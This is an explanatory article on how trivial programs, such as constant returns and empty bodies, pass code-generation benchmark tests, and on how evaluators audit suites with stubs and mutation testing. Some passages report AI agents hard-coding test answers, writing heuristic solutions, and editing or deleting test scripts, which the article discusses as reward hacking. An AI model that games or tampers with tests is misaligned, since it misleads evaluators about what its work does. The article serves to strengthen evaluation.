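# Trivial programs that pass tests by chance in the evaluation of code generation

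## Trivial programs and how tests judge code

Researchers measure how well a language model writes code by giving it programming tasks, running the programs it writes and checking the results with tests. A collection of such tasks with a scoring rule is a benchmark. A trivial program is one that ignores its task, for example by returning the same value whatever the input. Sometimes a trivial program passes the tests anyway, because the results they check for happen to be the value it returns. Take a function that must tell whether a number is a Woodall number, that is, a number of the form m·2^m − 1 (the sequence begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383):

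```python
def is_woodall(n):
    return False

assert is_woodall(254) == False
assert is_woodall(200) == False
assert is_woodall(100) == False
```

All three tests pass. The function computes nothing, and it gives the wrong answer for 383 and for every other Woodall number.

The task comes from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. The MBPP tests for it are a little better than these. One of the three calls the function with 383 and expects True, so `return False` passes only the other two.

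### Tests, expected values and reference solutions

Each line above that begins with `assert` is an assertion. Python evaluates the comparison and stops with an error if it is false. A test runs the program on a chosen input and makes one or more assertions about the outcome. The expected value, here False, is the value that the test compares with the program's output. All the tests for one task form its test suite. Most benchmarks also include a reference solution, a program supplied as a correct answer to the task. For MBPP, crowdworkers wrote the task description, the function and the three tests, and their function had to pass all three.

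That requirement shows that the tests accept a correct program, but not that they reject a wrong one. The three tests at the top of this page would have met it.

Some tests don't check a program's output. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, lists test patterns that trivially wrong programs are likely to pass. These include a test with no assertion, a test that asserts `True`, and a test that asserts only that the program exited with return code 0. Any program that starts and stops without crashing will pass the last one.

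Before running the code became the usual way to grade it, most work compared the text of a generated program with the text of the reference solution, either by checking for an exact match or by computing a similarity score such as BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. But two programs can do the same thing and look very different. For example, renaming the variables in a program lowers its BLEU score without changing its behaviour.

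*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. The BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reported that BLEU was sometimes inversely related to correctness on its benchmark of 10,000 tasks from coding websites. Austin and colleagues found little correlation between the two on MBPP. Chen and colleagues thought that perhaps the most convincing argument for using tests was that human developers judge code by running tests on it.

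The field therefore had good reason to move to tests. Text comparison did have the accidental advantage that it would have given `return False` a low score, because it looks nothing like a program that checks for Woodall numbers. Tests check only how a program behaves on a handful of inputs.

Austin and colleagues noticed a task that asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of its tests used a string with more than two of that character, and every solution their model wrote deleted all of them. To see how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 MBPP tasks. The model solved 33 of the tasks according to the original tests, but only 29 when its programs had to pass both sets, so about 12% of the tasks that looked solved were not. Most of the programs that passed only the original tests were not trivial, because they did part of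 the task, but those tests did not check the rest.

The share can be much higher where a task has few tests and few possible answers, such as YES and NO. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 two-test tasks that GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model of the time, had passed, and found that 8 of the passes were false. They put the false positive rate below 1% because they divided those 8 by the 886 two-test tasks that the model had not really solved. That rate describes the tests fairly, but anyone interpreting the model's score needs to know that two-thirds of its passes on these tasks were false. A stronger model, with many real solutions, would show a smaller share.

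### Strict scoring, partial credit and pass@k

Under strict scoring, a benchmark counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test. Partial credit also gives points to programs that pass only some of the tests. On the real Woodall task, `return False` scores zero under strict scoring and two-thirds under partial credit if all tests have equal weight.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported both "strict accuracy" and "test case average" for APPS. GPT-Neo passed 10.15% of the tests but solved only 1.12% of the tasks. The two measures can also rank the difficulty of tasks differently. The larger of two GPT-2 models solved a smaller share of interview-level tasks than of introductory ones (0.70% against 1.30%) but passed a larger share of their tests (9.11% against 7.40%). Programs that always print a common answer would produce that pattern, but the figures alone can't establish the cause.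 When Chen and colleagues ran Codex on APPS, they reported only strict accuracy. They wrote that the APPS paper had included the average just to reduce variance, because the strict results were so low.

A model usually writes a different program each time it tries a task, so evaluators often draw several samples. The measure called pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs for each task, with n at least as large as k (they used n = 200), counting the number c that pass, and averaging this quantity over the tasks:

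1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose all k from the failures. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that a random group of k contains no passing program. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives about 0.49 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

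The formula doesn't account for why a program passed. If the two passing programs both consist of `return False`, the task still scores 0.53. A large k makes this much worse. Suppose a model writes 200 programs for one task, and 199 fail while one returns a constant that happens to satisfy the tests. The task's pass@1 is 0.005, which hardly anyone would notice in an average, but its pass@100 is 0.5.

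Pass@k is still the standard measure five years later. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, uses pass@1 with a single program per task on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 764 extra tests per problem.

### What trivial programs look like

Trivial programs take a few recurring forms:

- An empty body, or in Python a bare `pass`, the statement that does nothing. A Python function like this returns None.
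- A default return, meaning the plainest value of the right type: 0, False, an empty string, an empty list or dictionary, None in Python or null in Java.
- A fixed string. Contest tasks often have the program read its input and print an answer, so the trivial program prints NO every time.
- The input, unchanged. This passes a test of a sorting function if the list in the test is already in order.
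- An agent that stops at once. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, with tools such as a command line, and its trivial program is a do-nothing run, which leaves everything as it was.

Evaluators write some trivial programs on purpose, as stubs, to find out whether the tests reject them. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this for the CoderEval benchmark in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Their stubs were `return null` for Java functions that should return an object, `return 0` for Java functions that should return an integer, and `return None` for Python functions. For 9 of the 230 Java tasks, an empty function body passed the tests.

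Models also write trivial programs unprompted, mostly when a task is too hard for them. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among the programs OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote for contest tasks, an average of 4.5 in every 50 were trivial on APPS and 91.6 in every 1,000 on CodeContests, or about 9% on both benchmarks. Current models are far stronger, so this figure is a poor guide to how often they do it. The paper's definition is still useful: a program is trivial if it gives the same output for different inputs or always returns its input. A machine can check this easily, but the result depends on which inputs it tries. A correct Woodall checker also returns False for 254, 200 and 100, so it would look trivial if tested only on those inputs.

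Programs that look different can also produce the same test results. In *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) built three kinds of what they call degenerate programs. One had only a return statement in its body, another had fifty print statements that print the numbers from 1 to 50, and the third had only a comment repeating the task description. All three return None, so a test that checks only the return value gives the same result for each.

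### Accidental passes, hard-coding and tampering

An accidental pass occurs when a program does not do what the task asked, but its output happens to satisfy the check. Two other kinds of undeserved pass need separate treatment, mainly because different methods catch them.

Some trivial programs are hard-coded, meaning that they contain the answers to tests the model has seen. Austin and colleagues found an example in a task that asked for a function to identify Woodall numbers. The prompt showed all three tests, and their model wrote a function that returns True if the input is 383 and False otherwise. This function passes all three tests but returns False for every other Woodall number, including 1, 7 and 23. They found hard-coding only very occasionally.

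The other is tampering, where an agent changes the grader, for example by editing the expected values or the script that runs the tests.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard contest problems. Each came in a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the test script. The agents could edit all of these files, so they could easily hard-code answers or change the tests. Without telling the agents, the researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. On the 145 problems with clear statements, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the held-back tests, as one would expect, since a table of known answers is useless on new inputs.

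Held-back tests are less effective against programs that exploit a lopsided set of expected values. Gabor and colleagues' category of "heuristic" solutions includes programs that compute the answer for small inputs but return a fixed value, such as 0, for all large ones. In three cases, a heuristic solution from Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4, passed both the visible and the held-back tests. The researchers attributed this to a poor distribution of test cases. If 0 is the right answer for nearly every test in a pool, it will also be right for nearly every test held back from that pool. A program that returns the same value for every input has the same advantage.

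An agent that tampers with the tests may still write correct code. In one run, Google's Gemini agent modified the test script before its last round of testing, but its solution was also correct under the original script. In six other runs it deleted the script, apparently as routine cleanup, and the code was correct each time. An evaluator has to monitor the files to catch tampering, but an accidental pass leaves the files untouched and the grader working as designed.

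Intent matters to Gabor and colleagues because they study reward hacking, in which an agent pursues a high score at the expense of what the designer wanted. They call heuristic solutions misaligned behaviour but stop short of calling them reward hacking, and allow that some may be a best effort. Intent does not affect the accuracy of a score, however. A model may write `return False` because it has given up, or because most of the tests it saw expected False. In both cases the benchmark counts an unsolved task as solved, and the remedy is to add a test with 383 in it.

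That remedy applies only when the constant answer is wrong, and for some tasks it is right. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) examines ExeBench, a collection of C functions that researchers use to evaluate decompilers, which turn compiled code back into source code. In one part of the collection, about a third of the functions have an empty body, a single return statement or at most two lines. A decompiler that reproduces an empty function is correct, so no new test should fail it, but a large share of such functions does raise the average score. *Code2Bench* (2025) deals with the problem during task selection by tracing every path through a candidate function and excluding the function if all paths return only constants. In an existing benchmark, the reference solution can usually show whether the constant answer is right. If it returns anything else on some valid input, the constant program is wrong,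 and a test using that input would catch it.

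## How a default return comes to match the expected values

Test writers sometimes choose only inputs whose expected value is the default return, so a constant program passes. Sometimes they don't compare values, and check only that the program ran without an error or that its output has some property that empty output also has. This happens in published benchmarks. Besides the nine CoderEval tasks that accept an empty function body, *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) found 17 more that accept a body with only a return statement, such as `return null` or `return 0`.

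Several of the best examples come from automatic program repair, in which software edits a faulty program until it passes its tests. Researchers in that field encountered the problem years before anyone benchmarked language models on code.

### Expected values that equal the default

Programmers learn to test edge cases such as an empty string or an empty list. The right answer for an empty input is usually zero or another empty value:

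```python
def count_vowels(text):
    return 0

assert count_vowels("") == 0
assert count_vowels("tsk") == 0
```

A good suite might well contain both tests, but they don't distinguish a working function from `return 0`. Even people who set out to write harder tests sometimes write ones that a default return passes. For the MBPP task about removing the first and last occurrence of a character, Austin and colleagues wrote two extra tests. One uses a string with many copies of the character, which catches programs that delete all of them. The other, `remove_Occ("", "l") == ""`, might catch a program that crashes on an empty string, but `return ""` passes it.

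Search functions have a related weakness, because they need some way to report that they found nothing:

```python
def first_index(items, target):
    return -1

assert first_index([4, 8, 15], 7) == -1
assert first_index([], 3) == -1
```

When the expected value is −1, an evaluator who tries only `return 0` as a stub will wrongly conclude that no constant can pass the tests. Contest problems often use −1 or a word like IMPOSSIBLE to mark inputs that have no solution, and a random input may well be one of them.

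Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, guard against this when they turn contest problems into training exercises with randomly generated inputs. They run each input generator several times at the same difficulty setting and require that it produce enough different correct answers, with no single answer making up too large a share. They do this partly because a model in training could otherwise collect rewards by exploiting the lack of variety.

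Most interesting properties that a yes/no function can check for are rare. If someone picks numbers without much thought and checks whether they are Woodall numbers, the answer will be False nearly every time. Another MBPP task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (2 × 37 − 1). Its tests use 70, 23 and 73, for which the expected values are False, False and True. The test author evidently looked for one positive example and then added negative ones, as in the Woodall task. The positive example is enough to make `return False` fail under strict scoring, but if the author had not looked for one, `return False` would have passed all three tests.

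### Tests that only detect errors

A test can also run the program and never look at the result. A test with no assertion is easy to spot, but others look like real tests until one traces what happens:

```python
def parse(text):
    return None

def test_parse():
    try:
        data = parse('{"a": 1}')
        assert len(data) > 0
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Here `len(None)` raises an error, the `except` line catches it, and the test ends normally. A failed assertion is also an exception in Python, so this test would pass even if `parse` returned an empty dictionary. The code simplifies an example in *ProgramBench*, whose test generator produced such tests often enough that the researchers wrote a tool to flag them. The tool also flags an assertion inside an `if` that has no `else`, since the assertion is skipped when the condition is false. After they added this tool and also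 ran the tests against a dummy program during test writing, the average share of tests that the dummy passed fell from 18.5% to 3.7%.

Checking the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops, can catch a trivial program if the test expects both success and failure. One ProgramBench test for the compression tool zstd first checks an intact file and expects exit code 0. It then changes one byte of the file, checks it again and expects a code other than 0. A program that always exits with the same code fails one of these checks. Tests that only expect success are weaker because a program that always exits with 0 can pass them.

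GenProg, a repair tool from 2009, makes random changes to a faulty program and keeps the variants that pass more tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found that for 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts checked only for exit code 0, so a patch could pass them without producing the right output.

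The result would not have held up even with better scripts. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 were equivalent to deleting a line or block of code, or inserting a single `return` or `exit`. GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that satisfied the test suites for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg.

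Most of a patched program of this kind still works, so it is not trivial, but the part under repair has been removed and the tests still pass. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, describes a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server. The suite had five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests altogether. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

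### Properties that empty output satisfies

Some tests do examine the output, but only for a property. This is a reasonable way to test when many outputs are acceptable, or when the author doesn't want to work out the exact answer. It fails if the property holds for an empty result:

```python
def sort_numbers(items):
    return []

def is_sorted(xs):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]))

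assert is_sorted(sort_numbers([3, 1, 2]))
```

The function `is_sorted` compares each element with the next one. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, and Python's `all` returns True when it has nothing to check. The empty list is in fact sorted, a statement logicians call vacuously true, but the test doesn't check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which sorting also requires. Both `return []` and `return [0]` therefore pass.

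GenProg arrived at a default return by itself when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg bypassed the faulty code and made the program always return an empty list, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Weimer gives the same account in the 2013 talk, and gives more tests as the remedy. The two accounts are not independent, since Weimer is also an author of the later paper, but they come from someone who worked on the tool.

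A test that makes assertions only inside a loop over the rows of a result also passes when the result is empty, because no assertion runs. *ProgramBench* therefore flags loops that have no length check before them. It also flags tests whose assertions are all negative, for example that the output does not contain the word "error", because a program that prints nothing satisfies them all. A negative assertion is harmless when the test also has a positive one. For example, a ProgramBench test for the database program DuckDB runs a query that should select Bob and leave out Alice. The test checks that "Alice" is absent from the output and that "Bob" is present, so a program that prints nothing fails the second check.

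Limits on time and resources are properties too. Weimer describes a test that passes if the program finishes within ten seconds, which an empty program does. In another project, the researchers limited programs' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses almost none.

A comparison with an expected value can fail in the same way if the expected value is empty or missing. In one GenProg experiment, the tests compared each program's output with trusted output stored in files, and one candidate program deleted the files. Lehman and colleagues report that from then on every candidate received a perfect score, so programs that had not tampered with the files passed by accident. This can also happen when no files are deleted. A database query that returns no rows will match a reference query that returns none, and a numerical check with a generous tolerance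 may accept an array of zeros as close enough.

Weimer suggested checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass each test. GenProg once produced a program that always crashed but still passed, because two layers of the test software interpreted an error code differently.

### The odds of passing every test

For tests that compare values, a little arithmetic gives a sense of how likely an accidental pass is. Suppose a task has m tests, and each expects the default return with probability p, independently of the others. A default return then passes all of them with probability

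p^m

For a yes/no function there are two constants to worry about. `return False` passes if all m tests expect False, and `return True` passes if all m expect True. Both can't happen at once, so the probability that one of the two constants passes is the sum

p^m + (1 − p)^m

where p is now the probability that a test expects False. With three tests and p = 0.5, this is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. A quarter of such tasks would accept a program that ignores its input, even though the expected values are perfectly balanced on average. Balance is also the best case, because for any m above 1 the sum is smallest at p = 0.5:

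| Probability that a test expects False | 3 tests | 8 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.0002% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 5.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 43% | 12% |

Adding tests works very well in the top row and poorly in the bottom one. Random inputs can give far worse results than the bottom row. Only 15 Woodall numbers are below one million, so if an evaluator tests `is_woodall` on random integers in that range, p is 0.999985. `return False` then passes all of 100 random tests 99.85% of the time, and all of 1,000 random tests 98.5% of the time. It always fails a single hand-picked test on 383, which is a Woodall number.

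Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, also assume independently drawn tests in their model of how developers can choose among candidate programs. They measure the similarity of two programs by the average share of tests on which both give the same output, so p is the similarity between the constant program and a correct one. They prove that this average is a much less noisy estimate than a check for agreement on every test. However, it gives the constant program a score of about p no matter how many tests there are, whereas the chance of agreeing on all m tests shrinks as p^m, so partial credit needs its own correction.

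### Why real tests are not independent

One person or one generator usually writes all the tests for a task, so if the expected value in the first test is False, the expected value in the second is more likely to be False too. Programs that return a constant therefore pass more often than the formula predicts.

In a made-up benchmark, each test expects False with probability 0.9 in half of the tasks and 0.1 in the other half. On average, half the expected values in the whole benchmark are False, and putting p = 0.5 into the formula gives a 25% chance that a constant True or False passes three tests. The actual chance is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, for every task. The overall rate gives too low an estimate because p^m curves upwards as p grows, so the average of p^m over many tasks is at least as large as the average p raised to the power m (Jensen's inequality). In the extreme case, all the tests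 of each task share one answer, and returning that answer passes the task.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *HARDTESTGEN* when they generated tests for 26,600 contest problems. They point out that random inputs to a yes/no problem may all lead to Yes. They therefore have a language model list the possible categories of answer and write a separate input generator for each, which they run ten times. A yes/no problem should then get ten inputs of each kind. The model can still write a generator whose inputs don't lead to the intended answer. The tests remain valid in that case, because the expected outputs come from human-written solutions and not from the category label, but their balance is wrong. Counting the expected values afterwards would reveal the imbalance.

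Test writers can also make the expected values dependent in the opposite way, by making sure to include at least one True and one False. Neither constant can then pass, whatever p is. Whoever wrote the two MBPP tasks above seems to have done this with only three tests each. The formula therefore underestimates a constant's chance of passing when nobody balanced the tests and overestimates it when somebody did. It is useful for seeing how p and m matter, but it is a poor substitute for running the constants.

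### The Woodall task under both kinds of scoring

On the three real Woodall tests, `return False` earns two-thirds under partial credit and `return True` earns a third, while neither earns anything under strict scoring. The hard-coded program, which amounts to `return n == 383`, gets full marks under both. The table adds a fourth test, on the next Woodall number:

| Program | 383 → True | 254 → False | 200 → False | 895 → True |
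|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return False` | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| `return True` | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| `return n == 383` | pass | pass | pass | fail |

`return False` and the hard-coded program would both pass any additional negative tests, because they return False for every number that is not a Woodall number. A second positive test would catch the hard-coded program, at least until a model is exposed to that test too.

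Hiding the tests from the model would prevent it from hard-coding the expected values, but a program that returns a constant could still match them by chance. Austin and colleagues found some evidence that their model made little use of the tests it saw. It solved only three more problems with all three tests in the prompt than with one.

### How repeated attempts magnify an accidental pass

Suppose that a task's tests accept a certain stub, that 2% of a model's samples for the task are that stub, and that the rest fail. The chance that 100 samples contain no stub is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the task's pass@100 is about 87%. Its pass@10 is 18% and its pass@1 is 2%. (A particular run with exactly four stubs in 200 samples would give an estimate of 94% for pass@100. The 87% is the average over runs, since the number of stubs varies.)

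The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many tasks accept the stub. If 5% of tasks do, and the model can't otherwise solve any of them, the stubs add 0.1 percentage points to pass@1 and 4.3 points to pass@100. An evaluator could easily overlook the first increase, but the second could change a ranking.

In early MBPP results, Austin and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of 80 samples passed, and many of the solved tasks had only one or two passing samples. Most of those passes may well be genuine, since a weak model solves a hard task only occasionally. But they are worth reading by hand first, because a rare accidental pass counts the same in the totals.

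More attempts also change which tasks contribute passes. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. On the first, half the samples are correct and the rest fail. On the second, no sample is correct, but 2% are stubs that pass. With one attempt per task, about 4% of the expected passes are false (0.02 out of 0.52). With 100 attempts per task, using the same model and tests, the first task is almost certain to pass and the second has an 87% chance of passing, so about 46% of the expected passes are false.

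Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern with real models. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them against the much larger HumanEval+ suite. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, and weaker models had more of them. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The false passes include every kind of wrong program, so the figures don't show how many were trivial, but the mechanism does not depend on whether they were. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests.

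The same arithmetic applies when someone picks a program by sampling until one passes the tests. If a sample is correct with probability a and passes falsely with probability b, the first program to pass is correct with probability a/(a + b), however many attempts are allowed. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, two out of three accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false passes and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Past that point, the tasks still without a passing program were mostly hard ones, where the next pass was more likely to be false.

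## Running empty bodies and default returns against a test suite

An evaluator can find many accidental passes before any model has attempted a benchmark, by writing the trivial programs and running them. A task needs only a handful of stubs, and each takes about as long to test as a model's answer. (For agents, the counterpart is a do-nothing run.) The steps go in this order:

1. Run the reference solution several times. If it fails, repair or drop the task before going on.
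2. Replace the function's body with nothing, but keep its name, its parameters and the code around it. Run the tests.
3. Replace the body with a single return statement and run the tests again, once for each constant on a list for the return type.
4. Record which stubs pass, both on the whole suite and on each test.
5. Repair the tests of every task that accepts a stub, or drop the task.

Running the reference solution before the stubs shows whether a correct program can pass the tests. If a missing file makes every test crash, every stub fails too, and the task looks well tested. Repeated runs expose flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same program.

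The second step depends on the language. In Python, an empty body and `return None` behave the same, so steps 2 and 3 overlap. In Java, a function declared to return a value won't compile with an empty body, so this stub works only for void functions, which return nothing. A void function changes something else, such as a file or a stored total, and its tests have to check that change.

The results for individual tests show how much partial credit a stub would earn. *ProgramBench* also used them to clean up its suites, discarding every test that a dummy program passed. Feedback from the dummy and the tool that flags weak assertions made the tests harder for real models. Pass rates for four frontier models were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on tests written without these checks, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

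Discarding each test that a dummy program passes works when the dummy's output is unlikely to be right by chance. It doesn't work for a yes/no task. `return False` passes every test that expects False, so discarding those tests would leave only tests that expect True, and `return True` would pass them all. For a task like this, the evaluator should keep both kinds of test and require that `return True` and `return False` each fail at least one.

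### Which constants to try

Software engineers run the same check on ordinary programs, so ready-made lists of stubs exist. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) introduced the technique, called extreme mutation, which replaces a whole function body with nothing or a default return to see whether any test fails. *Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) presents a free tool of the same name that does this for Java. The last column of the table adds values that benchmark tests often expect.

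| Return type | Niedermayr and colleagues | Descartes | Worth adding for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (void) | empty body | empty body | |
| Boolean | false, true | false, true | |
| Integer | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Floating-point number | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Character | space, 'A' | space, 'A' | |
| String | "", "A" | "", "A" | YES, NO, IMPOSSIBLE; the input unchanged |
| Array or list | | empty array | [0]; the input unchanged |
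| Other object | an instance built for the purpose | null | an empty dictionary or set |

Checking a test suite with only one constant per return type is not enough. Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry illustrate extreme mutation with a factorial function, replacing its body first with `return 0` and then with `return 1`. If the tests call the function only with 0 and 1, `return 0` fails both tests but `return 1` passes both, because both factorials are 1. An evaluator who tried only `return 0` would wrongly accept the suite.

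Null is a particularly poor choice as the only stub value for an object, because it makes many tests crash, and a crash looks like a proper rejection. The `is_sorted` test, for example, crashes on None but accepts an empty list. Niedermayr and colleagues avoided null by writing code that built a suitable object for each type, but this took extra work, and they did it for only three of their projects.

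If the tests list their expected values, the evaluator can use those values as the constants that the trivial programs return. When every test compares the output with an expected value, the most frequent expected value passes the most tests, and it passes the whole suite only if all the expected values are the same. A fixed list of constants is still necessary for tests that check a property of the output or only whether the program crashed.

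### The audit of CoderEval

CoderEval contains 230 Java tasks and 230 Python tasks, based on functions from open-source projects. Crupi and colleagues wanted to use it to find out how well language models judge whether code is correct. They needed reliable test results for this. If a wrong program passed the tests and the model rightly called it wrong, the study would have counted that as a mistake by the model. They therefore checked the tests before using them:

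| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 230 | 230 |
| Reference solution fails | 20 | 39 |
| Empty body passes | 9 | |
| Default return passes | 17 | 1 |
| Tasks left | 184 | 190 |

A stub passed the tests for 26 of the 210 Java tasks with a working reference solution. A program generator that wrote an empty body for every void function and a default return for every other function would therefore score 12.4% on these tasks.

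The much lower Python figure, 1 of 191 tasks, isn't evidence that the Python tests are stronger than the Java tests. Crupi and colleagues tried only `return None` in Python, because Python functions don't have to declare a return type, and did not try `[]`, `0`, `""` or `False`. A Python function that returns a list or a number hardly ever has `None` as its expected value, so this stub was the least likely to pass. The Python and Java figures are both lower bounds, since each function got only one constant.

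Suppose a model passes 126 of the 210 Java tasks (60%), including all 26 that accept a stub. Removing those 26 tasks lowers its score to 100 of 184 (54%). Some or all of its programs for the 26 tasks may well be correct, but the tasks are removed because their tests can't distinguish a correct program from a stub.

Removing tasks can also raise a score, because a real attempt may crash where `return 0` would pass. If the same model had passed only 10 of the 26, its corrected score would be 116 of 184, or 63%. The score falls only when the model does better on the dropped tasks than on the whole benchmark, which here means passing at least 16 of the 26. The correction can also change a ranking. A second model that passes 120 of the 210 tasks (57%), including 14 of the 26, starts behind the first model but has 106 of 184 (58%) after the correction, which puts it ahead of the first model, whose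 corrected score was 54%.

In 2026, *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* repeated the checks on CoderEval's Java tasks with the same results and found three more tasks with flaky tests, which left 181. It also applied the stubs to the Java part of MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages. An empty body passed none of the 544 tasks (158 from HumanEval and 386 from MBPP).

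That finding is weaker than it sounds because nearly all HumanEval and MBPP functions return a value, so in Java an empty body would not compile. Default returns are a more informative check, and none seem to have passed either, since the study dropped only three flaky tasks and kept the other 541. The results probably differ from CoderEval's because the HumanEval and MBPP tests call a self-contained function and compare its result with an expected value. CoderEval's functions depend on the surrounding project, and its tests may exercise that code without checking what the function contributed. As with CoderEval, the study tried only one constant per type, so some MultiPL-E tasks might still accept a different constant.

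### Functions whose removal no test detects

Ordinary software has the same problem as CoderEval. Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, but coverage doesn't measure whether any test checks the result. Mutation testing does, by making many copies of the program, each with a small change such as `==` turned into `!=`, and running the tests on each one. The copies are called mutants, and a mutant survives if all the tests still pass. A large program can have tens of thousands of mutants, which makes the method slow. Extreme mutation needs only one or two per function.

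Niedermayr and colleagues explain the idea with a small class, given here in Python instead of Java:

```python
class Calculation:
    def __init__(self):
        self.value = 0

    def add(self, x):
        self.value += x

    def is_even(self):
        return self.value % 2 == 0

calc = Calculation()
calc.add(6)
assert calc.is_even()
```

The test runs every line, so coverage is 100%. But if the body of `add` is removed, the value stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes. Niedermayr and colleagues call a function pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none of them fails when its whole body is removed.

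A function that returns a value counts as pseudo-tested only if the tests accept both constants. By this rule `is_even` is properly tested, because `return False` fails. But `return True` passes, so a model could write that and pass a benchmark task that asked for `is_even` and had only this test.

Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, call a function partially tested if its tests accept only one of the two constants. Partially tested functions are also a problem in a benchmark, since a model needs only one constant that works. Published rates of pseudo-tested functions therefore underestimate how many functions would accept some stub. Trying more constants widens the gap, because fewer functions count as pseudo-tested when their tests must accept every constant, but a benchmark audit may find more tasks that accept at least one.

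Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 open-source Java projects, six with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and eight with system tests, which run the whole program. They recorded which tests ran each function, then replaced one function's body at a time with an empty body or a default return and reran only the tests that used it. They left out constructors, functions that were already empty, and one-line functions that only read or set a stored value. On average, 11% of the replaced functions were pseudo-tested, meaning that no test failed after the replacement, in the projects with unit tests and 35% in those with system tests. The share ranged from 1.9% in Apache Commons Lang, a library of basic utilities, to 71% in LittleProxy.

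System tests probably do worse because they run hundreds of functions and then compare a single end result, such as a report, so a function can run without affecting that result. Benchmarks that test a function written by a model by running a large program around it are likely to have the same problem.

A larger study, *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018), ran Descartes on 21 open-source Java projects. Of the 28,808 functions whose bodies it replaced, 2,540, or 9%, were pseudo-tested. Every project had some, including two small libraries whose tests ran 97% and 98% of the lines. Nearly two-thirds of the pseudo-tested functions were void or returned a boolean.

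The share of pseudo-tested functions ranged from 1% to 46% across projects, but the top figure depends heavily on which functions the researchers excluded. It comes from SCIFIO, a library for scientific image formats. Its tests ran 895 functions, but only 158 remained after the exclusions, and 72 of these were pseudo-tested. Those 72 are 8% of all the functions the tests ran. Sixty-two of them belong to a single class, which writes descriptive data into medical images, and the tests don't check that the data is there.

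The industrial case study by Betka and Wagner covered a Java project from the semiconductor industry with more than 11,000 unit tests. Of its 2,041 functions, 291, or 14%, were pseudo-tested. The researchers examined 25 of these more closely. Eight had tests with no assertions. Three had good tests that missed something, such as the header of a table whose rows they did check. The tests ran the other 14 only incidentally, for example to write a log. The researchers chose the 25 to be as varied as possible, so these counts don't estimate how common each cause is.

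The CoderEval figure of 12% is close to the rates for unit tests, even though CoderEval's functions were chosen for having tests. The counting rules differ, so the similarity may not mean much. But taking functions and tests from respected projects doesn't guarantee that the tests will reject an empty body.

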